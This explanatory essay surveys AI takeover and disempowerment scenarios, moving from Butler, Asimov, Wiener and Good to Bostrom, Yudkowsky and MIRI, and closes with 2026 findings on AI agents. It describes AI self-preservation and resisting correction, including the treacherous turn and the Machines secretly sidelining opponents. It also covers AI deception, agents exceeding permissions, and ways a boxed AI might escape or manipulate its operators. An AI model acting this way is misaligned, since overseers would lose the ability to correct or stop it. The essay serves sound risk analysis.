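# Long-run scenarios in which AI takes over human decisions, and how their risks are judged

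## What it means for AI to take over decisions

In scenarios where AI takes over human decisions, advanced AI makes decisions that people, firms and governments make today, on matters ranging from hiring to public spending to war. In some scenarios, AI systems seize the power to decide. In others, people lose it as AI replaces them in many small steps, a small group uses AI to take it from everyone else, or a society deliberately gives it to AI because it expects better government. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about how likely each scenario is and which would be bad.

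Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Both terms describe ability rather than power, and a superintelligence could be limited to answering questions while people make all the decisions. An AI is aligned if its aims match those its makers or humanity intended. No developer can yet guarantee alignment. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that developers still lack a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. They add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

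### A ladder of authority

Take a government's annual budget. A finance ministry forecasts revenue, collects requests from the other ministries and proposes who gets what, and then a parliament votes. AI could enter this process with four different amounts of authority:

1. Advice: the AI forecasts revenue and points out doubtful requests. Officials write the budget.
2. Approval: the AI drafts the whole budget, and nothing takes effect until humans sign it.
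3. Veto: the AI sets the budget, and the money flows unless humans step in to stop or change it.
4. Final authority: the AI sets the budget, and no minister, court, parliament or voter can overrule it.

Moving from approval to veto means that if parliament is distracted, the AI's budget goes through instead of there being no budget. Every arrangement up to and including veto is still delegation, which means letting an AI decide within limits that a person or institution sets and can change. Final authority is the power to make a decision that no one can overrule.

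Finance ministries still use AI mostly for advice. The OECD's survey of practice, *AI in public financial management*, describes it as an assistant for small chores and an advisor that makes forecasts. Ministries prefer predictive systems, which estimate what will happen, to prescriptive ones, which suggest what to do. Russia's finance ministry is testing a system that goes a little further. *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026), which draws on an interview with an academic at the government's Financial University, reports that an AI agent makes the first check of ministries' spending requests and leaves specialists to decide the non-standard cases. Whether this is approval or veto depends on whether a person also checks the standard cases, which announcements often don't specify.

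Australia reached veto with much cruder technology, simple automation that was hardly AI. From 2016, its Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes with averaged annual tax figures and sent out debt notices with no human check. Anyone who disagreed had to produce old pay records. According to the OECD, the scheme issued 470,000 incorrect notices, worth EUR 775 million, and a ruling that the calculations were unlawful came only in 2019. People could contest the decisions the whole time, but for three years that did not stop the scheme.

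Engineers have their own scales of autonomy for AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) runs from an agent that may only observe to one that acts alone within fixed limits and passes some of its authority to other agents. The top level in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) is an agent that makes and executes decisions without human intervention, within policies that an organisation has authorised. In both 2026 schemes someone outside the system still sets the limits, so neither reaches final authority, probably because final authority is a political condition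 that no product setting can express.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unsupervised. If they are right, an AI that becomes more capable gains autonomy only if someone grants it or the AI acts without permission.

### Doing the work and having the last word

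An AI's authority over a decision doesn't depend on how much of the work it does. An AI that only approves or rejects a budget's total has full authority over the budget, while one that writes every line may have none. Pistillo and colleagues make this distinction by dividing research at AI companies into execution, review and decision-making. AI can take over any of these while people keep the others.

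It is harder to tell who controls a decision when the humans who formally make it depend on AI for their information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyzes a similar problem between superiors and subordinates. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information, and how much of it a subordinate has is affected by the superior's workload and the urgency of the decision. A minister who receives a 4,000-page AI draft the night before the deadline has formal authority but little real authority. Aghion and Tirole found that giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Relying on AI involves roughly the same tradeoff.

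A budget process can slide from approval towards veto without any change in the law. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks and genuinely override the recommendation; otherwise it risks becoming ceremonial.

Human oversight may also fail when the overseer is diligent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people as they oversaw AI agents writing code. They tested the code and reviewed the output, but they didn't run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at catching defects varied a lot. The sample is small, and findings about software may not apply to decisions such as budgets. Still, the result casts doubt on relying on human sign-off, because these people were actively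 checking the work and thought they had done the job.

AI agents can also produce far more activity than people review. Pistillo and colleagues analyze figures that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published about its internal agents. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50, or at most one in a million of all transcripts.

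People can stay in charge without reviewing everything, just as a minister does without reading every invoice. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that fixed permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can preserve control without manual approval of each action, provided people can still constrain the system when conditions change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving each action is becoming hard to sustain, and reports growing support for matching the form of oversight to the length and stakes of a task.

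### Taking authority back

Revocability is the practical ability of humans to take back authority they have given to AI. This ability is the actual difference between a veto and final authority, regardless of the law.

Reversing a decision is different from recovering the power to decide. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the designer chooses whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on the action itself. A parliament that can veto any part of next year's budget still cannot unspend this year's money. It would be more worrying if a country could reverse every payment but no longer employed anyone who could draw up a budget. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

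How quickly people stop an AI agent also matters. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues count such gaps as temporary, unintentional transfers of control, because the agents can keep acting until somebody stops them.

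### Four routes, and where they lead

Suppose an AI someday sets a country's budget and no one can overrule it. This could happen in at least four ways.

Suppose an AI decides a country's budget. This could have come about in several ways. In a takeover, the AI seized control of the treasury's systems against human wishes. In what writers call gradual disempowerment, officials trusted the AI's draft a little more each year, the experts retired, and parliament stopped proposing amendments, without anyone choosing the outcome. In a capture, a president and the company running the AI used it to put the budget out of everyone else's control. In a handover, parliament debated the question and voted to give the AI the final say.

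An end state is the lasting arrangement of power and welfare in which a scenario finishes. It covers who can overrule whom and how well people live, but not how the arrangement came about, so quite different histories can produce the same end state. In capture, final authority rests with a very small number of people as long as the president's circle can still command the AI. The result matches the other three only if the circle also loses control of the AI, or dies and leaves it enforcing the circle's rules.

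Conversely, one route can lead to several end states. A vote to hand decisions over to an AI might lead to centuries of good government if the AI is aligned, or to extinction if it is misaligned.

Keeping routes and end states apart affects how one reads evidence. Security measures that would stop a seizure do nothing about a parliamentary vote. Sienicki and Sienicki put this generally: blocking one necessary step lowers the risk from that pathway, but a claim about overall risk has to look at the alternative routes too. And the experts do not worry only about rebellious machines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 risks. The centralization of power came out among the five most severe for the next five years. It was also one of five risks that the panel gave more than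 a 10% chance of catastrophic harm even with pragmatic countermeasures in place. (These are averages of belief, and "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of the end of humanity's prospects.)

Real cases will mix the routes. Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the continuing delegation of AI research to AI agents inside the leading companies, until no human remains in the loop. Managers choose each step under competitive pressure, but nobody ever has to decide to delegate all of the research. This makes Handoff closer to drift than to handover, as those terms are used here. It could also turn into something like a seizure if a misaligned agent trains its own successors and passes the misalignment on.

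### Existential catastrophe with no deaths

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by a permanent bad state. Sienicki and Sienicki recount that in 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom already included events that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, as well as those that annihilate it, and that in 2020 Toby Ord treated extinction as one of a larger group of threats. Sienicki and Sienicki list three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no possible recovery, and permanent human disempowerment.

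Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. The argument for counting it as an existential catastrophe is that humanity's potential includes the futures people could still choose and build. If they can never again influence which of these futures happens, most of that potential is gone, even if everyone is healthy and rich. Someone who cares only about how well lives go may see little to regret if people live comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that the classification rests on value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

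They represent effective human agency at a time $t$ by a number, $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). They use "agency" to mean the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This doesn't require supervising every action.

Permanent disempowerment then means that people have lost that influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. If a country gives its budget to an AI for ten years but keeps trained staff and a working legal route to take it back, its people might lose that influence over the budget, but they would still have a realistic means of restoring it.

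A low $H_{\text{agency}}$ describes how things are. It is not a forecast, and for forecasts the two authors use a separate quantity, the probability of avoiding permanent loss given some hazardous process. One can believe that human agency is high today and still put that probability low. Their accounting for total risk is useful for the same reason:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

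$E$ is the event that any of the three endpoints occurs, $C$ is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints given that catastrophe. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of catastrophe were 10% and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ were 80%, the first term would be 10% × 20% = 2%. The second term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe first, such as gradual disempowerment. Anyone who estimates the risk only from the likelihood of a catastrophe is treating the second term as zero, perhaps without realizing it.

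The agency scale, which Sienicki and Sienicki themselves call conceptual shorthand, cannot measure very much. It has no calibration, so 0.4 is not twice 0.2, and no threshold marks where disempowerment begins. It doesn't show which decisions people can still contest, though losing control of hospital rosters is very different from losing control of the army. It also doesn't show how influence is spread among people, which makes it nearly useless for assessing capture, where a dozen people may have enormous influence and eight billion have none. Nor can any value on it show permanence. Two countries might both stand at 0.1 today when only one of them can recover, and even fifty years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

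### What AI can do in December 2026

The prospect of AI taking over decisions was remote while AI could do little of the work, but AI now does most of the work in at least one industry, AI development. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while humans supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The company also ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

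People at these companies still set the broad research direction and make major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI will develop its own successors without human direction, review or authorisation, though they have an obvious interest in appearing close to this.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, but only 13 use it to support policymaking, where the stakes are higher and judgments are easier to contest.

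## From machine rule to superintelligent takeover, 1863 to 2014 and since

Writers imagined machines ruling people long before any machine could do office work. In many early accounts, people give way to machines they have come to depend on. The argument that a superintelligence would seize control against human wishes came later. Most of its parts appeared separately between 1950 and 1993, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined them over the next two decades.

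### Butler and Asimov on rule by useful machines

In an 1863 letter that appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, the English writer Samuel Butler asked which creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth. Butler had been reading Darwin, and he treated machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than animals do and is shaped by usefulness to people rather than by natural selection. He argued that people are creating their own successors because they keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves.

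Butler's machines take over without rebelling. Humans become to them what horses and dogs are to humans, and probably live better than before, because the machines need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. The machines treat people well only as long as they need them. Butler thought machines might eventually reproduce on their own, and that people would be delighted to help bring this about.

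Samuel Butler ended "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) by demanding that humanity destroy every machine at once. If people find that impossible, he argued, their servitude has already begun. His tone is joking, but whether people could still give up their machines is a fair test of revocability, meaning whether they can take back control. His scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment than to takeover.

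Two years later Butler took the other side in a second article for the same New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines are extra limbs, and that it is a mistake to see them as creatures that might triumph over mankind. He described an umbrella as an organ for staying dry, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If he was right, more powerful machines simply make people more powerful. People still argue about whether AI is a tool or an agent. The answer depends in large part on whether the machine chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, which Butler had no reason to consider in the age of steam engines.

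In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) imagined machines that make good decisions. In the closing story, "The Evitable Conflict", computers known as Machines run the economies of the world's four regions. Small problems appear, including overproduction at World Steel, a two-month delay on a canal in Mexico, and a drop in output at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that a movement called the Society for Humanity is ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the movement.

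The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that this won't work. Whenever an executive disobeys, the Machine treats the disobedience as data and biases its next instruction so that the executive's deviation produces the right result. The Machines make the errors deliberately, to ease their opponents out of important jobs. One man loses his factory and gets another post where he can do no damage. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and losing them would harm humanity, so they protect themselves first. They won't explain any of this, because the explanation might make people unhappy.

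Calvin reasons that the Machines preserve themselves in order to pursue their benevolent goal, and this kind of reasoning later became central to the takeover argument. The human officials keep their titles, and one regional head insists that the Machine is only a tool. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials have formal authority but the Machines have real authority. When Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its future, Calvin answers that it never had any, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces. That isn't a very good answer, because the climate, unlike the Machines, never adjusted itself to defeat people who were trying to escape it.

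*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, describes Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947). In the story, machines that must serve, obey and guard people from harm protect them so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists.

### Wiener on the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) treated the danger as a problem of engineering rather than fiction. He argued that a machine no cleverer than its makers could still be fast enough to finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing, so human criticism would come too late.

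Wiener's evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer hadn't foreseen. Wiener expected militaries to train learning machines for nuclear war on war games, because nobody could survive enough real nuclear wars to supply the data. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also warned that a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

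Wiener warned that people who use such machines had better be sure that they have put in "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The warning combines two problems. The stated purpose may be wrong, and people may be unable to correct it in time. People can correct a slow machine with the wrong purpose before it does serious harm, but one that acts quickly and irreversibly can cause a disaster even if it is not very intelligent.

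An off switch solves less of this than it seems to, because an operator who doesn't know what the machine is doing doesn't know when to switch it off. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. He also thought that people want machines to be both intelligent and completely obedient, as Roman slaveholders wanted educated Greek slaves to be, but that the more intelligent a machine is, the less they can count on its obedience.

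### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's machines learn, but they don't build better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good added that step. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He guessed that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with Newton's only slightly more than the baby's. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

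Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to confer by satellite and join into a single machine. He thought this was a possible route to world government.

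The version that everyone cites is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Better machines would design better ones still. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
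5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 also requires each improvement to make the next one large enough to sustain an explosion. Surpassing human designers only starts the process. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, the second adds 5 and the third 2.5. If the gains keep halving, the machine improves forever but never gains more than 20 points in total. If each redesign instead adds 10% more than the one before, the total gain has no limit. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine allows either outcome.

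The condition in step 5 is strange because people are to learn how to control the machine by asking it. They would have to trust its answer before they had any independent way to check it, so the machine must already be honest and cooperative when it overtakes them. People often quote the passage without this condition, which makes Good seem more relaxed than he was. But he opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

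By 1970 Good had thought more about what an uncooperative machine might do. Muehlhauser quotes his reply to the suggestion of switching off the power. Good said the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

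In 1966 Cade, a writer whom Muehlhauser also quotes, explained why a government would give such a machine authority, which Good's argument does not explain. He argued that a nation that spends a fortune on a superhuman machine will want its advice on major policy. Restricting the machine's information would make that advice worse, but leaving it unrestricted would virtually surrender control to the machine. A nation that holds back also risks being dominated by others that go ahead. Cade expected this process to end in a single central authority over the whole Earth, without any machine having to rebel.

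### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the end of human supremacy. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) collected on organism.earth, he described a future in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought of these machines as humanity's offspring, carrying on its culture without its genes. Later writers call approval of such an outcome successionism. Muehlhauser quotes Moravec's reason for hurrying towards this future, which is that a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will sooner or later threaten any culture, and a larger and more capable one has a better chance of surviving.

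Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described how people might live alongside such machines. He expected robots with human-scale reasoning between 2030 and 2040. Robots would take over industry and enrich its owners, until voters taxed the robot companies to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Humans would never share the vote with robots. The law would also require companies to build human rights and antitrust rules into their machines' desires, along with "police" clauses that make law-abiding machines suppress outlaws.

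Moravec's plan for keeping final authority over machines far cleverer than their owners is fairly detailed, but it works only if builders can give a machine exactly the desires they intend. Moravec thought they could, after some tuning, because a builder can make a robot that enjoys serving. The plan also leaves a large gap, because companies would move research into space, where divisions that outlived their parent firms could rewrite themselves without any voters to stop them. He expected these free machines to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy" and sometimes to consume slower neighbours. A 1999 review in The Futurist of his later book *Robot* reported his musing that humans might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

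Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more worried. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument, including the condition that the machine be docile, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts driving progress and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

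He then argued that the obvious precautions would fail. Laws against building such a machine would only ensure that someone else got it first, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. Locking the machine up would fail because, if it thought a million times faster than its keepers, each minute of their time would give it almost two years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Building in strict rules would make it less capable than unrestricted versions, which competition would then favour.

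Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Brains might be far more powerful than they seem, and hardware might stop improving because people couldn't manage the complexity of designing it. He also considered making humans more intelligent instead, and at first hoped this would be safer. But one of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", which is a version of what writers on this subject now call capture.

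### The takeover argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the fullest statement of the takeover argument, and it draws heavily on Yudkowsky's earlier essays. In outline:

1. AI can become superintelligent, and may do so quickly once it can improve itself.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Developers are unlikely to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they intend.
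4. Most final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same intermediate things, such as survival and resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
5. A superintelligence that gets far enough ahead has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination.

If all five hold, the first superintelligence will probably take control and keep it, and will use the world for purposes that people don't share.

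According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could understand human morality perfectly, and even win arguments about it, yet have a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) that has nothing to do with morality. This undercuts the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and do it. The thesis is compatible with objective moral truths, since an agent can know a truth without caring about it. But it is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It gives no reason to expect bad goals, so it is not enough on its own to show that AI is dangerous.

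That step is the claim that developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend, a worry Wiener had already raised. Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that leaving out one of them can ruin the result. Bostrom called it "perverse instantiation" when a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate, as Williamson's machines did.

Instrumental convergence explains why a misaligned superintelligence would come into conflict with people even when its goal has nothing to do with them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the case in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. For example, an AI with final authority over a country's budget might have the single goal of a low deficit. It couldn't lower the deficit after being replaced, so it would have a reason to prevent its replacement even if it didn't fear death. It would also have a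 reason to stop parliament from giving it a new goal, because nobody would then pursue the old one. More computing power, money and influence would help it keep the deficit low, so it would have a reason to seek them even if it didn't love power.

An AI willing to resist human correction might still look safe for years, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose it expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it lets humans correct it, 90% if it resists and wins, and nothing if it resists and loses. With a probability $p$ of winning, resistance is worth $0.9p$, which exceeds 0.6 only when $p$ is greater than two thirds. Below that point the AI cooperates and looks obedient to the people watching it. If its chances rise above two thirds, it resists, even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom named this the treacherous turn.

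The argument ends in a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. The definition doesn't mention AI or misrule, so Good's United Nations oracle or a world government might qualify. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, a singleton needn't manage everything directly and could permit many forms of organization beneath it. It might also destroy the civilization it came from.

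Whether one AI could get that far ahead depends on the speed of improvement. Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and $R$, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, $O$ grows along with $I$. If $R$ stays constant, growth is exponential. If $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, growth is only linear, and if $R$ rises faster than that, progress slows. Good left the same gap between his third and fourth steps, since he did not establish how $R$ changes as $I$ grows.

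The faster AI ability grows, the larger the advantage a project gains from a given lead. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, the leader is about 19% more capable when ability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Bostrom thought that a fast transition to superintelligence, over days or less, would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, and that a slow one over decades probably would not.

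An agent with such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom discussed this case and replied that an AI might lack the internal divisions, aversion to risk and moral scruples of human governments. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend on the AI's character as well as its abilities.

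### What a singleton should do

Someone who thinks a singleton is unavoidable will want to decide its purpose beforehand. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

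Under this method, the AI starts from what people want ("volition"), corrects for their ignorance and the flaws they themselves regret ("extrapolated"), and looks for agreement among the results ("coherent"). Suppose a man asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in the other. An AI following his extrapolated volition would give him the other box, because he wants the diamond. Applying the method to all of humanity is meant to avoid permanently building the morality of one programmer or one century into the machine.

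Critics can object to each stage of the proposal. People might still disagree after extrapolation, leaving the AI little to act on. The outcome may also depend on the order in which the AI corrects their beliefs, or on which minds it includes. If the AI overrides someone's actual wishes, that person can't verify that their wiser self would have approved. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point from which extrapolated humanity could choose some other arrangement, and he later advised against attempting anything so ambitious with the first advanced AI. But during that initial period the AI would still have the final say on what humanity really wants, and Asimov's Machines could have described their own policy in much the same way.

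### Would one AI leap ahead?

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson accepted that AI could transform the world and that growth could accelerate enormously, but he denied that one small project was likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson argued from economic history. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size could bring doubling times of weeks or months. Yet the first farmers and industrialists gained a great deal without taking over the world, because others copied them, traded with them or hired away people who knew the methods. Hanson also thought that most progress, including progress in AI, comes from a huge number of small improvements that no single team can produce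 alone, so an AI improving itself in isolation would be competing with the entire outside economy.

Yudkowsky replied that the evolution of the brain was a better guide than economic growth, all of which happened with the same human brain. Natural selection went from the ancestors of chimpanzees to humans without an enormous change in brain design, yet humans could do vastly more. An AI able to redesign its own thinking would be changing what had stayed fixed throughout Hanson's data. Hanson answered that humans owe much of their advantage to culture accumulated over many generations, so a single clever brain is less formidable than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests.

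In *The Problem* (2024, revised 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, restates the case for rapid progress. It first claims that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the game, surpassed every human player after three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A larger human brain would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have interfered with walking, while a larger AI sometimes needs only more chips.

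These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stall for long at the level of the best scientists, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly it will get far beyond that level. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules supply a perfect simulation, and nobody has a perfect simulation of an economy or a war.

MIRI's argument also does not rely on some of the older assumptions. MIRI argues that AI progress is unlikely to stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these goals will very likely be wrong, and that building such systems would be lethal. None of these claims requires a single AI to leap ahead of all the others. If Hanson is right and many superintelligences arise together, they could still collectively defeat humans. But that version needs its own argument, because rival AIs might check one another or find it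 useful to keep humans as allies.

The development of AI has not fit either debater's view well. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that a small team would find the key insights and jump ahead, but progress has required giant companies, enormous amounts of computing power and many successive models. Hanson expected hand-gathered knowledge to matter more than general learning methods, but the general methods have worked better. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI now leads about a quarter of research and development work at Anthropic, so machines now do part of the work of designing machines, as Good's argument requires. But OpenAI is automating its research too, which looks more like the world of competing projects that Hanson described.

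### Do trained systems have goals?

The convergence argument applies to agents with lasting final goals, and critics doubt that training produces such agents. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI model until its outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and the resulting tendencies may not add up to a single aim. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, argued in 2022 that a trained system does not automatically seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it, just as a person who learned to cook through praise may end up caring about food.

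Many goals are also limited, which the argument tends to leave out. An AI that has to book a flight by five o'clock gains little from seizing a power station. And a model may pursue opposite aims in different conversations, depending on its instructions, in which case it would have no lasting goal to protect from change.

MIRI nevertheless considers goal-oriented behaviour very likely in a superintelligence, and there is a good practical reason to agree. To finish a project lasting months, a system must keep aiming at the result while its plans fail and circumstances change, which is a large part of what having a goal means. Customers will pay for systems that can do this, so companies will train them to do it. Such a system may have no goals that outlast the project, but a long enough project gives it plenty of time to seek money and access and to resist interruptions.

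The weakest step in the argument is still the one from having goals to protecting them forever. Humans pursue careers for decades but also change their minds, sometimes on purpose. Good's selfish machine that won't design its replacement would be a familiar kind of agent, but other kinds are possible. A system whose aims shift unpredictably may be less likely to carry out a long secret plan, but it wouldn't necessarily be safe, because it is also harder to trust with tasks such as managing a budget.

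### Does intelligence bring power?

Intelligence doesn't automatically bring control of an army. New technology requires physical experiments, which take time, and factories, which somebody has to build. The outcome of a plan that depends on how millions of people react may be impossible to predict. In a 1962 note to Good's essay, an editor remarked that some scientific problems might hold up a very capable AI for a long time, and that humans might gain clues from experiences they couldn't translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research. Asimov had made the same point with cotton buyers, who judge a bale by feeling and tasting a tuft. The Machines can't replace them because the buyers can't explain what they are testing for.

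MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Under that definition, a superintelligence would necessarily be powerful, but it remains uncertain whether and how soon an AI that excels at intellectual tasks would acquire the other capacities. Someone who defines superintelligence by intellectual tasks alone still has to explain how the AI would gain control of factories and weapons.

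There are a few answers to this objection. An AI could persuade or pay people to act for it, as Good imagined with the operators. It could break into computer systems, or run thousands of copies of itself. It might also start with power that people have already given it. Asimov's Machines can defeat their opponents because humans have put them in charge of the economy, which Calvin calls the greatest of weapons. An AI that already drafts the budget, manages the power grid and writes the software of its own monitors would need much less ingenuity than one locked in a laboratory. So the strength of the objection depends partly on how much people have delegated by then. Arguments about takeover often treat the AI's abilities as the only variable, which seems to me a mistake.

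### What AI agents' behaviour in 2026 shows

Early writers had to reason about imaginary machines, but laboratories and evaluators now report on real ones. Their reports are much more relevant to some of the premises than to others.

Wiener's point about speed has the best support. In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues discuss, a person was soon reviewing the agent's misbehaviour, yet the company took hours to stop the run, even though people had the information and the ability to stop it.

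The incident also confirms that capable agents sometimes do things their developers don't want, but it doesn't show why. An agent that exceeds its permissions to complete a task is consistent with instrumental convergence on a small scale, because extra access helps with almost any task. It is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that training rewarded finished work and didn't reliably penalize shortcuts. Neither explanation requires a final goal that persists after the task is done. Anthropic's figures can't settle the question, because a transcript flagged by an automated monitor still needs human review and may turn out to be harmless.

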